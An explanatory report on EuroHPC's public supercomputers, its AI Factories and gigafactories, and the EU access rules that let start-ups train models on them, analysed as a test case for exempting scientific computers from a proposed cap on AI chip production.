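# EuroHPC AI Factories and the opening of public supercomputers to commercial AI developers

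## Europe's public supercomputers and the idea of limiting AI chip production

The European Union and a group of participating states buy supercomputers and share out time on them through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). It dates from 2018, and its machines have mainly been used for research in areas such as climate modelling, new materials, medicines and engineering. Since 2024, EU law has also given it the task of supporting companies that train artificial intelligence, under the name AI Factories. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven much larger, industry-led sites called AI gigafactories.

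The EuroHPC programme is relevant to the debate over whether governments should limit global AI chip production. One version of such a limit would exempt scientific computers. The EuroHPC machines began as scientific computers, but companies now train models on them, so the exemption would have to account for machines with both uses.

### Who pays for the machines and who runs them

A supercomputer consists of many processors connected so that they can work on one problem at the same time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation* (2018), which led to the joint undertaking, puts the number at hundreds of thousands or millions of computing units. Engineers measure speed in floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second. An exascale machine can perform a billion billion (10 to the power of 18) of them each second, or one exaflop per second. JUPITER,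 at the Jülich research centre in Germany, reached 1.000 exaflop per second on the standard benchmark in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), an edition of the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. The only three faster machines were all in American government laboratories.

The joint undertaking is based in Luxembourg and has a mandate until the end of 2033. Ducznal's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure* lists its members as the EU, 37 participating states and three private members. The EU's contribution for the 2021 to 2027 budget period was initially capped at €3.08 billion. In 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* raised the ceiling to €4.12 billion, on condition that the participating states at least match it.

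According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking announces five sites to host new world-class supercomputers* (2022), the EU offered to pay up to 50% of the total cost of an exascale machine and up to 35% of a mid-range one, with the host country or a consortium of countries paying the rest. A national computing centre installs and operates each machine. The joint undertaking owns the largest machines outright and co-owns the mid-range ones.

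Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which governs EuroHPC today, the EU's share of a machine's computing time depends on how much the EU paid and should not exceed half. The contributing states divide the rest. The EU and these states therefore both have a say in who can use a EuroHPC machine.

The joint undertaking has procured twelve supercomputers so far. The table shows six of them, with the purposes that EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers* gives for each.

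| Machine | Host | Accelerators | World rank, November 2026 | Stated uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | Nvidia | 5 | Climate, materials, models of the heart and brain; training of language models |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | AMD | 11 | Large simulations, data analysis; deep learning |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | Nvidia | 13 | Scalable computing, data analysis, urgent computing |
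| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | Nvidia | 18 | Medicine, drug discovery, energy, models of the earth; deep learning |
| Arrhenius | Linköping, Sweden | Nvidia | 45 | Climate, fluid dynamics, materials, life science; training of neural networks |
| Alice Recoque | Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | AMD | Arrives in 2027 | Climate, materials, personalised medicine; frontier AI models |

Most of the work so far has been fairly traditional science. The machines have been open to users since December 2021, and by October 2025 the joint undertaking had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025). (A node is one of the linked servers that make up a supercomputer, usually with several processors.) LUMI's operators report more than 4,600 projects in 40 scientific subfields on their machine alone (LUMI,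 2026). Their figure is probably higher because it includes projects that the contributing countries admitted on their own share of the time.

EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025) gives examples of what the projects do. On JUPITER, climate scientists ran the weather and climate model ICON for the whole earth at a resolution of about one kilometre, tracking energy, water and carbon through air, sea and land. Their work won the Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. Another team scaled up NEKO, a program that simulates the flow of liquids and gases, on LUMI and Leonardo. Such simulations help in designing safer aircraft and cleaner industrial processes. Destination Earth, the European Commission's project for a digital replica of the planet, used EuroHPC machines for climate simulations spanning several decades.

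### Why one chip serves a climate model and a language model

The large EuroHPC machines owe nearly all their speed to accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out many simple calculations at once. An ordinary processor has fewer, more versatile cores and copes better with work in which each step depends on the one before. On Leonardo, the accelerated part delivers 240 petaflops (0.24 exaflops) and the part with ordinary processors delivers 9 petaflops.

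Climate models suit accelerators because they divide the atmosphere and ocean into millions of small cells and apply the same equations to each, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on different cells at once. The computer calculates each cell's next temperature, wind and moisture from the current values in that cell and its neighbours. It then repeats the calculation for the next time step, a few seconds or minutes later in simulated time.

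A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. A machine computes with it by repeatedly multiplying long lists of numbers by large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is independent of the others, so thousands of processing units can work at the same time.

Three kinds of work with such models recur in EU documents:

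- Training sets the parameters. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each prediction was off, calculates for every parameter which small change would have reduced the error, makes the changes and goes on to the next examples. A large model needs this for trillions of words, on many accelerators at once, often for weeks.
- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples, for instance medical texts or a language that the original data covered poorly. It usually costs far less than the first training.
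- Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed and the machine only computes answers. One answer is cheap, but a popular service produces them by the million.

AI developers were first drawn to the public machines by the need to train models. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market when the plan appeared, argued that start-ups should have access because training and fine-tuning the most advanced models take large amounts of computing power (Breton, in *EU leadership in trustworthy AI*).

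Simulations and neural networks can run on the same chips. Vega, the EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, has 240 Nvidia A100 accelerators, each with 6,912 general arithmetic units and 432 "tensor cores", which are circuits specialised in multiplying tables of numbers. Simulations mostly use the general units, while neural networks mostly use the tensor cores. Both jobs also need a fast network between chips and run slowly without one, however good the chips are. Neighbouring regions of a simulated atmosphere must exchange values at their borders after every step, and accelerators that train one model together must keep exchanging their corrections to the parameters.

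The main technical difference is precision. Simulations usually use 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Leonardo's accelerators deliver 240 petaflops at 64 bits and up to 10 exaflops at 16 bits, roughly forty times as much. The world ranking uses the 64-bit figure, so it is a poor guide to how well a machine can train AI.

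Not every scientific computer depends on accelerators. Discoverer, in Bulgaria, has 1,128 nodes with ordinary processors and only 32 accelerators. A limit on accelerators would barely affect a machine like that, but it would affect JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo, which are also the machines that AI developers want to use.

### From research infrastructure to AI programme, 2018–2026

The purposes of the joint undertaking have widened through a series of dated decisions:

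- 28 September 2018: the Council of the EU, in which ministers of the member states sit, founds the joint undertaking with the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1488* (2018).
- 13 July 2021: a new regulation, 2021/1173, replaces the first and extends the mandate to 2033.
- 13 September 2023: Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announces a plan to let young AI companies use Europe's public supercomputers for training (von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*).
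- 17 June 2024: the Council adopts the AI Factories amendment, Regulation 2024/1732.
- 16 January 2026: a further amendment, Regulation 2026/150, creates the legal basis for AI gigafactories.
- 30 July 2026: the joint undertaking opens the tender for them.

Even before the later amendments, the 2021 regulation allowed a limited amount of commercial use at market prices. It lists engineering and manufacturing among the fields that supercomputers should serve, along with personalised medicine, weather and climate, clean-energy materials and drug design. It also mentions AI, though as one of several technologies that would work "in combination with" supercomputing.

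The 2024 amendment made AI development a purpose in its own right. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) defines a new class of AI-optimised supercomputer, "designed primarily for training" large general-purpose models and emerging AI applications. It defines an AI Factory as a centre that combines such a machine, or an AI partition of an existing one, with a data centre, support services and trained staff. An existing host can apply for AI Factory status if its supercomputer has enough capacity to train large models. By April 2026 the joint undertaking was overseeing 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

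The 2026 amendment rests on the Council's view that even the most advanced AI Factories will be capable of developing "mainly middle-range AI models". The next generation of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, would need sites with at least three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories have. Private consortia are to build and run gigafactories to meet this need. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists frontier training, fine-tuning and inference as their services, with public bodies buying part of the computing time. Researchers are among the intended users, but a gigafactory is clearly not a research computer that also serves some businesses.

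### A production cap and a scientific exemption

In this debate, a production cap is a proposed limit on how many AI accelerators the world's chip factories may make in a given period. It would restrict the supply of chips but not their use. A company could go on training models with the chips it had, but the world's total stock would grow more slowly than buyers wanted. A scientific exemption would leave chips for scientific computers outside the cap or reserve a quota for them within it. As of December 2026, no such cap or exemption is in force.

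The two forms of exemption would have quite different effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a cap allowed one million accelerators a year and that scientific centres wanted 50,000. If science were outside the cap, chipmakers would produce 1,050,000, and every additional machine classed as scientific, including commercial machines classed wrongly, would raise the total further. If science had a quota of 50,000 inside the cap, chipmakers would produce one million, leaving 950,000 for everyone else, and a misclassified commercial machine would take chips away from scientists.

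Exempting scientific computers from a limit on AI chip production would require someone to decide which computers count as scientific. LUMI and Leonardo show why this is hard to decide at the time of purchase, since a computer's use can change later. Both entered the world's top ten in 2022, a year before von der Leyen's speech. Their stated purposes then included climate, materials and medical research, so an official would have had good reason to exempt their chips. In 2023 the joint undertaking and the Commission launched the AI Grand Challenge, a competition whose four winning start-ups received 8 million GPU-hours on these two machines (a GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour). This required only a decision about who could use the machines, with no new chips or change of owner.

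Exempting scientific computers from a cap on AI chip production would create a difficulty if companies could train models on them. A few small models trained on spare capacity would hardly weaken a worldwide limit, but commercial use of a large and growing share of the time on exascale machines might. A government that wanted more AI computing than the cap allowed would also have a reason to call its next AI machine a scientific one.

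## Research use and commercial use in EuroHPC law

EuroHPC law draws its own distinction between research and commercial use, which determines who gets free computing time, who pays and who must share results. The distinction depends mostly on who the user is and who funds the work, and much less on what the user computes. A start-up training a model it intends to sell can therefore get the same free hours as a university.

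The main rules are in Articles 16 to 18 of Regulation 2021/1173, which the Council of the European Union adopted in 2021 and amended in 2024 and 2026.

### Article 16: what the machines are for

The 2021 wording of Article 16 opened the machines to public and private users but reserved them "primarily" for three purposes: research and innovation under public funding programmes, public-sector applications, and "private innovation activities of SMEs, where appropriate". Under the Commission's standard definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 employees and either a yearly turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Market value is not a criterion, so an AI start-up with 100 staff and a billion-euro valuation can still be an SME. If a larger company controls the start-up, the parent's staff and turnover count as well.

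The regulation sets no percentage for "primarily". Article 2 contains 31 definitions, but none for "private innovation" or "commercial purposes", so readers have to infer what those terms mean from how the articles use them.

Article 16 also requires users to live, be established or be located in a member state or in a country associated with certain EU funding programmes. For machines acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Israel and Tunisia. There is no ownership test, so the European subsidiary of an American company could qualify, though probably not as an SME if the parent is large. The Governing Board, on which the EU and the participating states sit, can admit users from elsewhere in justified cases.

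Industrial-grade supercomputers are exempt from the research-first rule. Article 13 provides for these machines, which are "primarily destined for use by industry" and have stricter security and confidentiality than scientific users need. The EU pays up to 35% of the purchase price and a consortium of private partners covers the remaining costs. This class has had a slow start. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists two Governing Board decisions, both posted on 17 November 2026, one cancelling the tender for an industrial-grade machine called INNOVATE and the other launching a new tender for one.

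### Article 17: who computes free

Article 17 sets the Union share. For most machines it equals the EU's contribution divided by the total cost of ownership, which covers purchase, operation and maintenance. If a machine cost €400 million over its life and the EU paid €160 million, the Union share would be 40%. The maximum is 50% for exascale, quantum and AI-optimised machines and 35% for mid-range and industrial-grade ones.

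Public-sector users pay nothing for time from the Union share. Companies of any size pay nothing for time used for research and innovation funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or Digital Europe, its programme for digital infrastructure and skills. The same applies to companies whose proposals earned a Seal of Excellence, a quality label for good applications that did not get funding. SMEs also pay nothing for time used for private innovation, again "where appropriate". The regulation's preamble justifies this last exemption by the "particular market failures" that small firms face.

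As a rule, applicants for free computing time go through peer review in a continuously open call. Projects that the EU considers strategic can skip the call. EuroHPC JU has given free time on this basis to Destination Earth, the digital replica of the planet, and in October 2026 it listed a decision continuing the arrangement for 2027 and 2028. The EU can also request direct access for emergencies or for cases it considers essential to its security and defence.

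Users who get free computing time usually have to share what they learn. Article 17(7) requires them to take an "open science approach" to the knowledge they gain, following the rules of Horizon Europe. SMEs doing private innovation are exempt. They still have some reporting to do, because AI Factory users generally commit to acknowledging the machine in related publications, contributing to dissemination events and submitting a final report, according to EuroHPC JU. None of these commitments requires a start-up to release its model, training data or code.

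### Article 18: commercial use and the 20% ceiling

Industrial use outside the free categories is commercial use. Under Article 18, commercial users pay per use at market prices, and the Governing Board sets the fee. The income goes into the joint undertaking's budget and helps cover its operational costs. The joint undertaking originally planned to price each machine separately, based on that machine's total cost of ownership, while keeping prices comparable with the market.

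Article 18(3) then limits commercial services to 20% of the Union's access time on each machine. This is a much smaller part of the whole computer:

- With a Union share of 50%, the ceiling is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10% of the machine.
- With a Union share of 35%, it is 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07, or 7% of the machine.

Karolina, the EuroHPC machine in Ostrava, Czech Republic, is an example of the smaller figure. IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* reports that 35% of the machine's capacity is reserved for projects from EuroHPC calls, so commercial customers could buy at most 7% of the machine from the Union share.

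The 10 per cent ceiling on commercial use still allows a lot of computing on a large machine. A machine with 10,000 accelerators running all year would provide 87.6 million GPU-hours, of which up to 8.76 million could go to commercial use. That is slightly more than the 8 million GPU-hours that the four winners of the AI Grand Challenge shared.

The ceiling applies to each machine separately, so the joint undertaking cannot sell 40% of one computer's Union time and offset this by selling none on another. Article 18 does not specify the period over which to measure the 20%. Hosts report on the use of access time every year, so a yearly calculation is the natural one, but the text would also allow a company to use far more than 20% in a single month. The Governing Board can set a lower limit for any machine. It must also monitor how much time each category of user gets, and it can change the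 allocation.

The larger gap is that the ceiling covers only paid commercial services. The regulation sets no numerical limit on the free hours that SMEs use for private innovation. The word "primarily" in Article 16 does not limit these hours either, because SME innovation is one of the primary purposes. In theory, start-ups developing products could use most of the Union's time on a machine without any of it counting as commercial use under the law.

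### Three companies under the same rules

This reading holds only if training a model for sale can count as innovation. One could argue that such training instead falls under Article 18, which covers "all industry users for commercial purposes", because a company that trains a model to sell it has a commercial purpose. The Governing Board could also rely on the words "where appropriate" to refuse free time to a start-up whose project was close to ordinary production.

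The preamble supports the more generous view. Recital 51 requires payment for "economic activities other than private innovation activities of SMEs". The exception would be unnecessary if private innovation were not an economic activity, so the Council evidently expected small firms to use free computing time for work they hoped to profit from. In practice, too, LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories* offers the industrial innovation track free to AI SMEs, including start-ups, "for innovation purposes" and refers other industrial applications to a paid service. The generous view is therefore very likely right for training. It is weaker for a company that wants to run a finished model for paying customers month after month, because that involves little innovation.

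The table applies the rules to three companies that use time from the Union share.

| Company and project | Price | Duty to share results | Counts towards the 20% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm training a model for sale | Free | No open-science duty | No |
| Large firm working in a Horizon Europe project | Free | Open science | No |
| Large firm buying hours for its own product | Market price | Unclear | Yes |

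A small firm keeps the benefit only while it remains an SME. Under the Commission's definition, a company loses SME status once it has exceeded the limits for two accounting years in a row. Developing the next version of its model would then count as commercial use, even if the code, data and customers were unchanged.

The large firm in the Horizon Europe project gets free hours only for applications related to the funded work. It has to share knowledge, but the programme's standard for research data, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", leaves it some room to protect trade secrets. Articles 16 to 18 do not prevent the firm from later selling a product that builds on the results.

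The regulation is inconsistent about whether paying customers must publish their results. Article 17(7) exempts only SMEs doing private innovation and requires open science from all "other users", which would include a car manufacturer that paid the full market price. Recital 51 limits the duty to users who benefit from free computing time. The recital's rule is more sensible, since few companies would pay market prices for computing and then share what they learned. But a recital cannot override an article, so the Governing Board would do well to settle the point in its access conditions.

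A scientific exemption based on these categories would have a weakness, because the small firm and the car manufacturer may run the same training program on the same accelerators, but only the manufacturer's hours would count as commercial.

### What the 2024 amendment changed

In Regulation 2024/1732, the Council of the European Union added a new class of AI-optimised supercomputers to the definition of a EuroHPC supercomputer, which brought them under the existing access rules. The joint undertaking owns them, and the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running them, including AI support services. An AI Factory can be a single centre or a distributed one, and it may use a section of a larger machine instead of one of these supercomputers.

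The amendment did not change Article 18, so AI-optimised machines have the same 20% ceiling on paid commercial use as machines for climate research. The Council instead provided for AI companies through the rules on the machines' purposes and access conditions.

The new Article 16(1a) requires AI-optimised machines, and older machines "upgraded for AI capabilities", to be used primarily for developing, testing, evaluating and validating large general-purpose models and emerging AI applications. The paragraph also lists developing other AI solutions that need supercomputing, and using large-scale AI algorithms to solve scientific problems. A biologist training a neural network on protein data fits this description, but a climate scientist running a conventional simulation does not, though the word "primarily" allows some such work. The list omits running a finished model for customers, whereas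 the later definition of an AI gigafactory expressly includes large-scale inference.

Article 16(1a), which describes the type of computing, applies alongside the older Article 16(1), which describes the users and their funding. A start-up training a language model satisfies both. A large company training the same model at its own expense satisfies only Article 16(1a) and has to buy its hours within the 20% limit on commercial use.

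Because upgraded machines are included, a computer can change its legal purpose after its purchase. Under the original Article 15, upgrades had tight limits:

- EU spending on all upgrades could not exceed €150 million for 2021 to 2027.
- A host could apply only between one and three years after its selection.
- Each machine could have one upgrade.
- The upgrade could cost at most 30% of the original purchase price.

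The 2024 amendment removed all four limits and named greater AI capability as a reason for an upgrade. This change may matter more than the new definitions to anyone designing a scientific exemption. A centre could buy a modest machine for simulations, obtain exempt chips for it, and later add far more accelerators for AI training under the same programme. An exemption decided only at the first purchase would not take the later accelerators into account.

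Article 16(2a) requires the Governing Board to write special access conditions for AI-optimised and AI-upgraded machines that take account of what start-ups and researchers need. These conditions must include "dedicated access" for start-ups and SMEs, but the paragraph does not reserve a percentage of machine time for them. The Board implements this through separate application routes for industry and science.

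The same paragraph admits only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI that are in line with EU values. The amendment does not define either term, limit the size of a training run, or require applicants to publish the model. Reviewers could use the condition to reject an application for its content, such as a system for manipulating voters, but it would not stop a company from training a very capable general-purpose model if the proposal met the Board's ethical criteria.

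### What changed in January 2026

Regulation 2026/150 took effect on 20 January 2026. Of the three articles on use and access, it changed only the first paragraph of Article 16. The Council of the European Union made private innovation by start-ups and scale-ups a primary purpose of the machines, as it already was for SMEs, and deleted the requirement that use "focus on civilian applications". Articles 17 and 18, including the 20% ceiling, stayed the same.

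The amended rules are not quite consistent in how they treat scale-ups. A scale-up is a young, fast-growing company, and many have outgrown SME status. Article 16 now includes scale-ups' innovation among the primary purposes, but Article 17(6) still makes use for private innovation free only for SMEs. On a literal reading, a scale-up with 400 employees must pay market prices, and its hours count towards the 20%. The open-science exemption in Article 17(7) also still names only SMEs. The new Article 12b makes private innovation on AI gigafactories free for both SMEs and scale-ups, so the Council could have written the wider rule into Article 17 too. It is hard to tell whether the Council left Article 17 unchanged on purpose.

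The deletion of the civilian focus changes less than it appears to, because the 2021 preamble already accepted cybersecurity applications with both civilian and military uses, and Article 17(9) already allowed direct access for security and defence at the EU's request. Still, the general rule no longer steers ordinary users towards civilian work. The same amendment also added "security-use needs" to the needs the systems should address, so EuroHPC status is now a weaker sign that a computer is used for peaceful science.

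The 2026 amendment also allows member states to give some of their own time on EuroHPC machines to the joint undertaking. This time becomes Union access time and must go primarily to start-ups and SMEs for research or innovation. The transfer might slightly raise the commercial ceiling. If a host with half of a machine's time gave up 10 percentage points, the Union would control 60%, and the commercial ceiling, which is 20% of the Union's share, would rise from 10% to 12% of the machine's total time. The regulation does not settle whether the ceiling should rise with such transfers.

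### The host states' share

Articles 17 and 18 apply almost exclusively to the Union's share of access time. The host country or countries decide how to use the rest. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract for mid-range machines, confirms that the host's state "defines and implements the allocation process for its share of access time". The 20% ceiling and the duty to charge market prices do not apply to that share.

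National practice varies accordingly. Half of LUMI's computing time goes to the EuroHPC share, and the partner countries allocate the other half by their own policies, treating it as an extension of their national computing resources (Lappalainen, in *LUMI for Business*). The joint undertaking and HammerHAI, a German AI Factory, will jointly allocate access to HammerHAI's new machine, with the German side following a national governance model. When it signed the purchase contract, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that the machine is intended mainly for start-ups and SMEs, though researchers will use it too.

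The ceiling applies only to the Union's share of a computer, so total commercial use could be much higher. If the states sold all their time, commercial customers could use 60% of a machine with a 50% Union share (10% from the Union and 50% from the states). With a 35% Union share, the total would be 72% (7% plus 65%). No host is likely to go that far. Article 16 covers the use of the entire machine, so its research-first rule should restrain the states too, and sales on this scale would be very hard to reconcile with "primarily". But the rule sets no numerical limit and is much harder to enforce than a percentage.

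It is less clear whether the "trustworthy and ethical" condition binds the states. The condition is worded generally and appears in Article 16, which covers whole machines. But the same paragraph requires the Governing Board to set access conditions "in accordance with Article 17", which gives the Board power only over the Union share. A national centre could reasonably argue that its own projects need only national approval.

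The joint undertaking can find out how a machine is used. Under the draft contract, the host must record access time and resource usage in a traceable form and report on them regularly. The joint undertaking may inspect the site and audit how the host allocates and uses the computer's resources. The Governing Board approved standard contracts for the AI machines in EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024), and new hosts need its permission to depart from them. Usage records should therefore exist for all the large machines, though they would show who used the hours more reliably than what the users meant to do with the results.

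### State aid and free computing time

EU State aid rules also limit the states' freedom. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union in principle prohibits member states from using public resources to give selected companies an advantage that distorts competition and affects trade between member states. Free GPU-hours can be such an advantage, because they save a start-up what a cloud provider would charge for them. The Commission can approve such aid, and some types are exempt from prior approval.

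Free computing time from the Union's share probably falls outside the State aid prohibition. The Commission does not treat funding as State aid if EU bodies, including joint undertakings, manage it centrally and member states do not control it. The Council nevertheless said in the preamble to the 2021 regulation that EU funding should be "consistent with State aid principles", so that it does not crowd out private money or create companies that depend on subsidies.

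The states' own share of computing time, by contrast, is a national resource, so a national centre that gives it free to a company developing a product is likely to be granting state aid. Since 2024 the EU's "de minimis" rule has allowed a member state to give one company up to €300,000 over three years without approval. At an assumed market price of €2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 150,000 GPU-hours, enough for a good deal of fine-tuning but far too little to train a large language model from scratch. To give more, the state would have to use an exemption, such as those for research projects or innovation by SMEs, or ask the Commission for approval. Exemptions usually cover only part of a company's costs.

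State aid law also concerns the public money that pays for the computer, since a subsidised centre that sells time competes with commercial cloud providers. The Commission's 2022 framework for research and innovation aid classes a research infrastructure's independent research and wide sharing of results as non-economic activities, and renting equipment to companies as an economic one. If a facility does almost exclusively non-economic work, all of its public funding can fall outside the State aid rules, provided that the economic work is ancillary and takes up no more than 20% of the facility's yearly capacity.

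This 20% State aid threshold applies to the facility's total capacity, whereas the 20% ceiling in Article 18 applies only to the Union's share. If a centre with a single machine and a Union share of 50% sold all the commercial time that Article 18 permits, it would use 10% of its capacity. The states could then sell another 10% before the centre reached the State aid threshold. Crossing the threshold is not illegal in itself, but public funding of the centre's economic activities must then comply with the State aid rules, and the centre must keep separate accounts for those activities.

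EuroHPC law leaves free hours for start-ups out of the commercial total because the user is an SME engaged in innovation. But under state aid law, classification depends on the activity, and a centre that provides computing to companies for product development may be performing an economic activity even if it charges nothing. If so, a machine intended mainly for start-ups, like HammerHAI's, would have difficulty qualifying as almost exclusively non-economic, even if its operator never sold an hour at market prices.

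## AI Factories and how a company gets computing time

Start-ups apply for free computing time on EuroHPC machines through the AI Factories. Most of the factories are existing supercomputing centres with extra staff and services. Many are still waiting for the AI machines that EuroHPC JU is buying for them.

### What an AI Factory adds to a supercomputer

Axner (2026), in *AI Factories Update*, a EuroHPC presentation, describes what surrounds the supercomputer in an AI Factory. The main parts are:

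- data facilities, including a "Data Lab" that gives developers access to public datasets and, under secure conditions, to data from industry
- support staff, who help companies get their programs running on many accelerators at once and teach courses
- a one-stop shop, so that a company can ask a single office about all of this.

Like an ordinary supercomputing centre, an AI Factory has a machine and people who help users. An ordinary centre's typical user is a researcher who knows how to prepare a program for a supercomputer and can wait months for an allocation, but an AI Factory also has to serve companies that have never used such a machine and want to start this month. Some factories specialise. HammerHAI in Stuttgart aims its services mainly at engineering, carmaking and manufacturing, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Services*, and the Dutch factory plans to concentrate on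 sensitive data such as health records.

An AI Factory Antenna is a national office that offers similar help but has no large computer of its own. It is tied to a factory in another country, and its users run their work remotely on that factory's machine. Axner presents antennas as a way to cover the whole EU without paying for a supercomputer in every country. The funding call reproduced by Ideal-ist allows an antenna to buy some accelerators for fine-tuning and testing.

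A company can rent accelerators by the hour from a commercial cloud, add more when it needs them and keep its product running on them for as long as it pays. An AI Factory instead gives a small company a fixed number of free hours, which the company has to apply for and use by a set date.

Lemke and Schneider (2025), in *The European Union's AI Factories*, doubt that this arrangement will do much for business. They examined the first thirteen factories and found that research institutions dominated the consortia running them, and that only three factories offered companies a link to funders. They expect the network to be good for research and medium-sized models, and useful to companies mostly for prototyping and fine-tuning. The make-up of the consortia is weak evidence that commercial use will be so limited, since a university computing centre can serve companies well. Their point about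 flexibility is stronger, because a start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular can't wait for the next application round.

### Nineteen factories and their machines

EuroHPC JU opened its calls for factory sites in September 2024 and chose the hosts in three rounds, which EuroHPC JU (2025) lists:

- December 2024: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden
- March 2025: Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia
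- October 2025: Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain.

That makes 19 factories in 16 countries, since Germany, Poland and Spain each have two. Other countries take part as partners. For example, Portugal, Romania and Türkiye joined the Barcelona factory, and five northern and central European countries joined the Finnish one, as EUbusiness reported. The 13 antennas extend the network.

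The factories and antennas have together mobilised €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). The first eight EuroHPC supercomputers cost €510 million to buy, excluding running costs. The expected total for EuroHPC's supercomputing infrastructure and AI Factories together over 2021 to 2027 is €10 billion. This figure often appears in discussions of the programme, and Lemke and Schneider incorrectly describe it as money already invested in AI factories.

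The €2.6 billion programme includes 15 new AI-optimised supercomputers and one major upgrade. The other three factories rely on large machines that EuroHPC JU had planned before it chose the sites. The table follows Axner's overview from January 2026.

| Computer for AI users | Factories |
|---|---|
| Large machine planned earlier | JAIF, Germany (JUPITER, now running); Pharos, Greece (Daedalus, under installation in January 2026); AI2F, France (Alice Recoque, due in 2027) |
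| Older machine, with an AI upgrade to come | BSC AIF, Spain (MareNostrum 5) |
| Older machine until a new AI machine arrives | LUMI AIF, Finland (LUMI); IT4LIA, Italy (Leonardo); L-AIF, Luxembourg (MeluXina); BRAIN++, Bulgaria (Discoverer); SLAIF, Slovenia (Vega) |
| New AI machine planned, no older one offered meanwhile | HammerHAI, Germany; MIMER, Sweden; PIAST and Gaia, Poland; AI:AT, Austria; CZAI, Czechia; LitAI, Lithuania; NLAIF, Netherlands; RO AI, Romania; 1HealthAI, Spain |

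Buying the new machines has taken time. In March and April 2026, EuroHPC JU published its Governing Board's choice of suppliers for HammerHAI, MIMER, IT4LIA and the MareNostrum 5 upgrade. The decision on LUMI-AI, the new Finnish machine, followed at the end of August. EuroHPC JU did not publish the approval to launch a tender for PIAST in Poznań until November 2026, twenty months after the site was selected.

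Until these machines arrive, companies mostly train on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and the other computers that EuroHPC JU bought before the AI Factories existed.

### The access modes

In 2024 companies and public bodies applied for AI computing through the same call (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Since April 2025 companies have had three routes of their own, called Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale, while science and EU-funded projects use a separate AI route. The older routes for conventional supercomputing remain open. The amounts in the table come mainly from the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025).

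| Route | Intended users | Amount | Duration | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputing | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Companies with some experience | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off date |
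| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after a cut-off date |
| Regular | Large conventional projects | 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months after a cut-off date |
| Extreme Scale | The largest conventional projects | 100,000 to 3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months after a cut-off date |

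Playground is for trying things out and offers 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about seven accelerators continuously for a month. The company submits a short application that explains why its project fits the call and names one machine. EuroHPC JU handles applications in order of arrival and checks only eligibility and technical feasibility, without ranking projects against each other (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025).

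Fast Lane works in much the same way but offers more hours and less support. Its maximum of 50,000 GPU-hours equals about 23 GPUs running continuously for three months, which is enough to fine-tune a fairly large model or train a small one.

Large Scale is the only industrial route with a full review of the project. The company must show that it needs the computing hours and can use them. After a technical check, experts judge the proposal on innovation and impact. Winners of the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding competition for start-ups, skip this evaluation and get priority, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025).

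There are usually two cut-off dates a month, so a company that has just missed one waits about four weeks for an answer. The wait is longer in summer. The 2026 calendar has no cut-off between 31 July and 15 September, according to Granted's grants database listing, *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*.

The upper limit depends on the machine and has changed over time. In autumn 2025 the largest possible Large Scale allocation was 2.4 million GPU-hours. The later call, as reproduced by Granted, sets a maximum of 4,644,864 GPU-hours per proposal on MareNostrum 5's accelerated part, and 339,000 per month. EuroHPC JU's worked example divides the total by the monthly maximum and gets 12 months, but the correct result is 13.7 months, which is longer than any allocation lasts. At the monthly maximum, a year-long project could use 4.07 million GPU-hours, equivalent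 to about 464 accelerators running continuously. MareNostrum 5 has 4,480 accelerators, so one company could use roughly a tenth of the accelerated part for a year.

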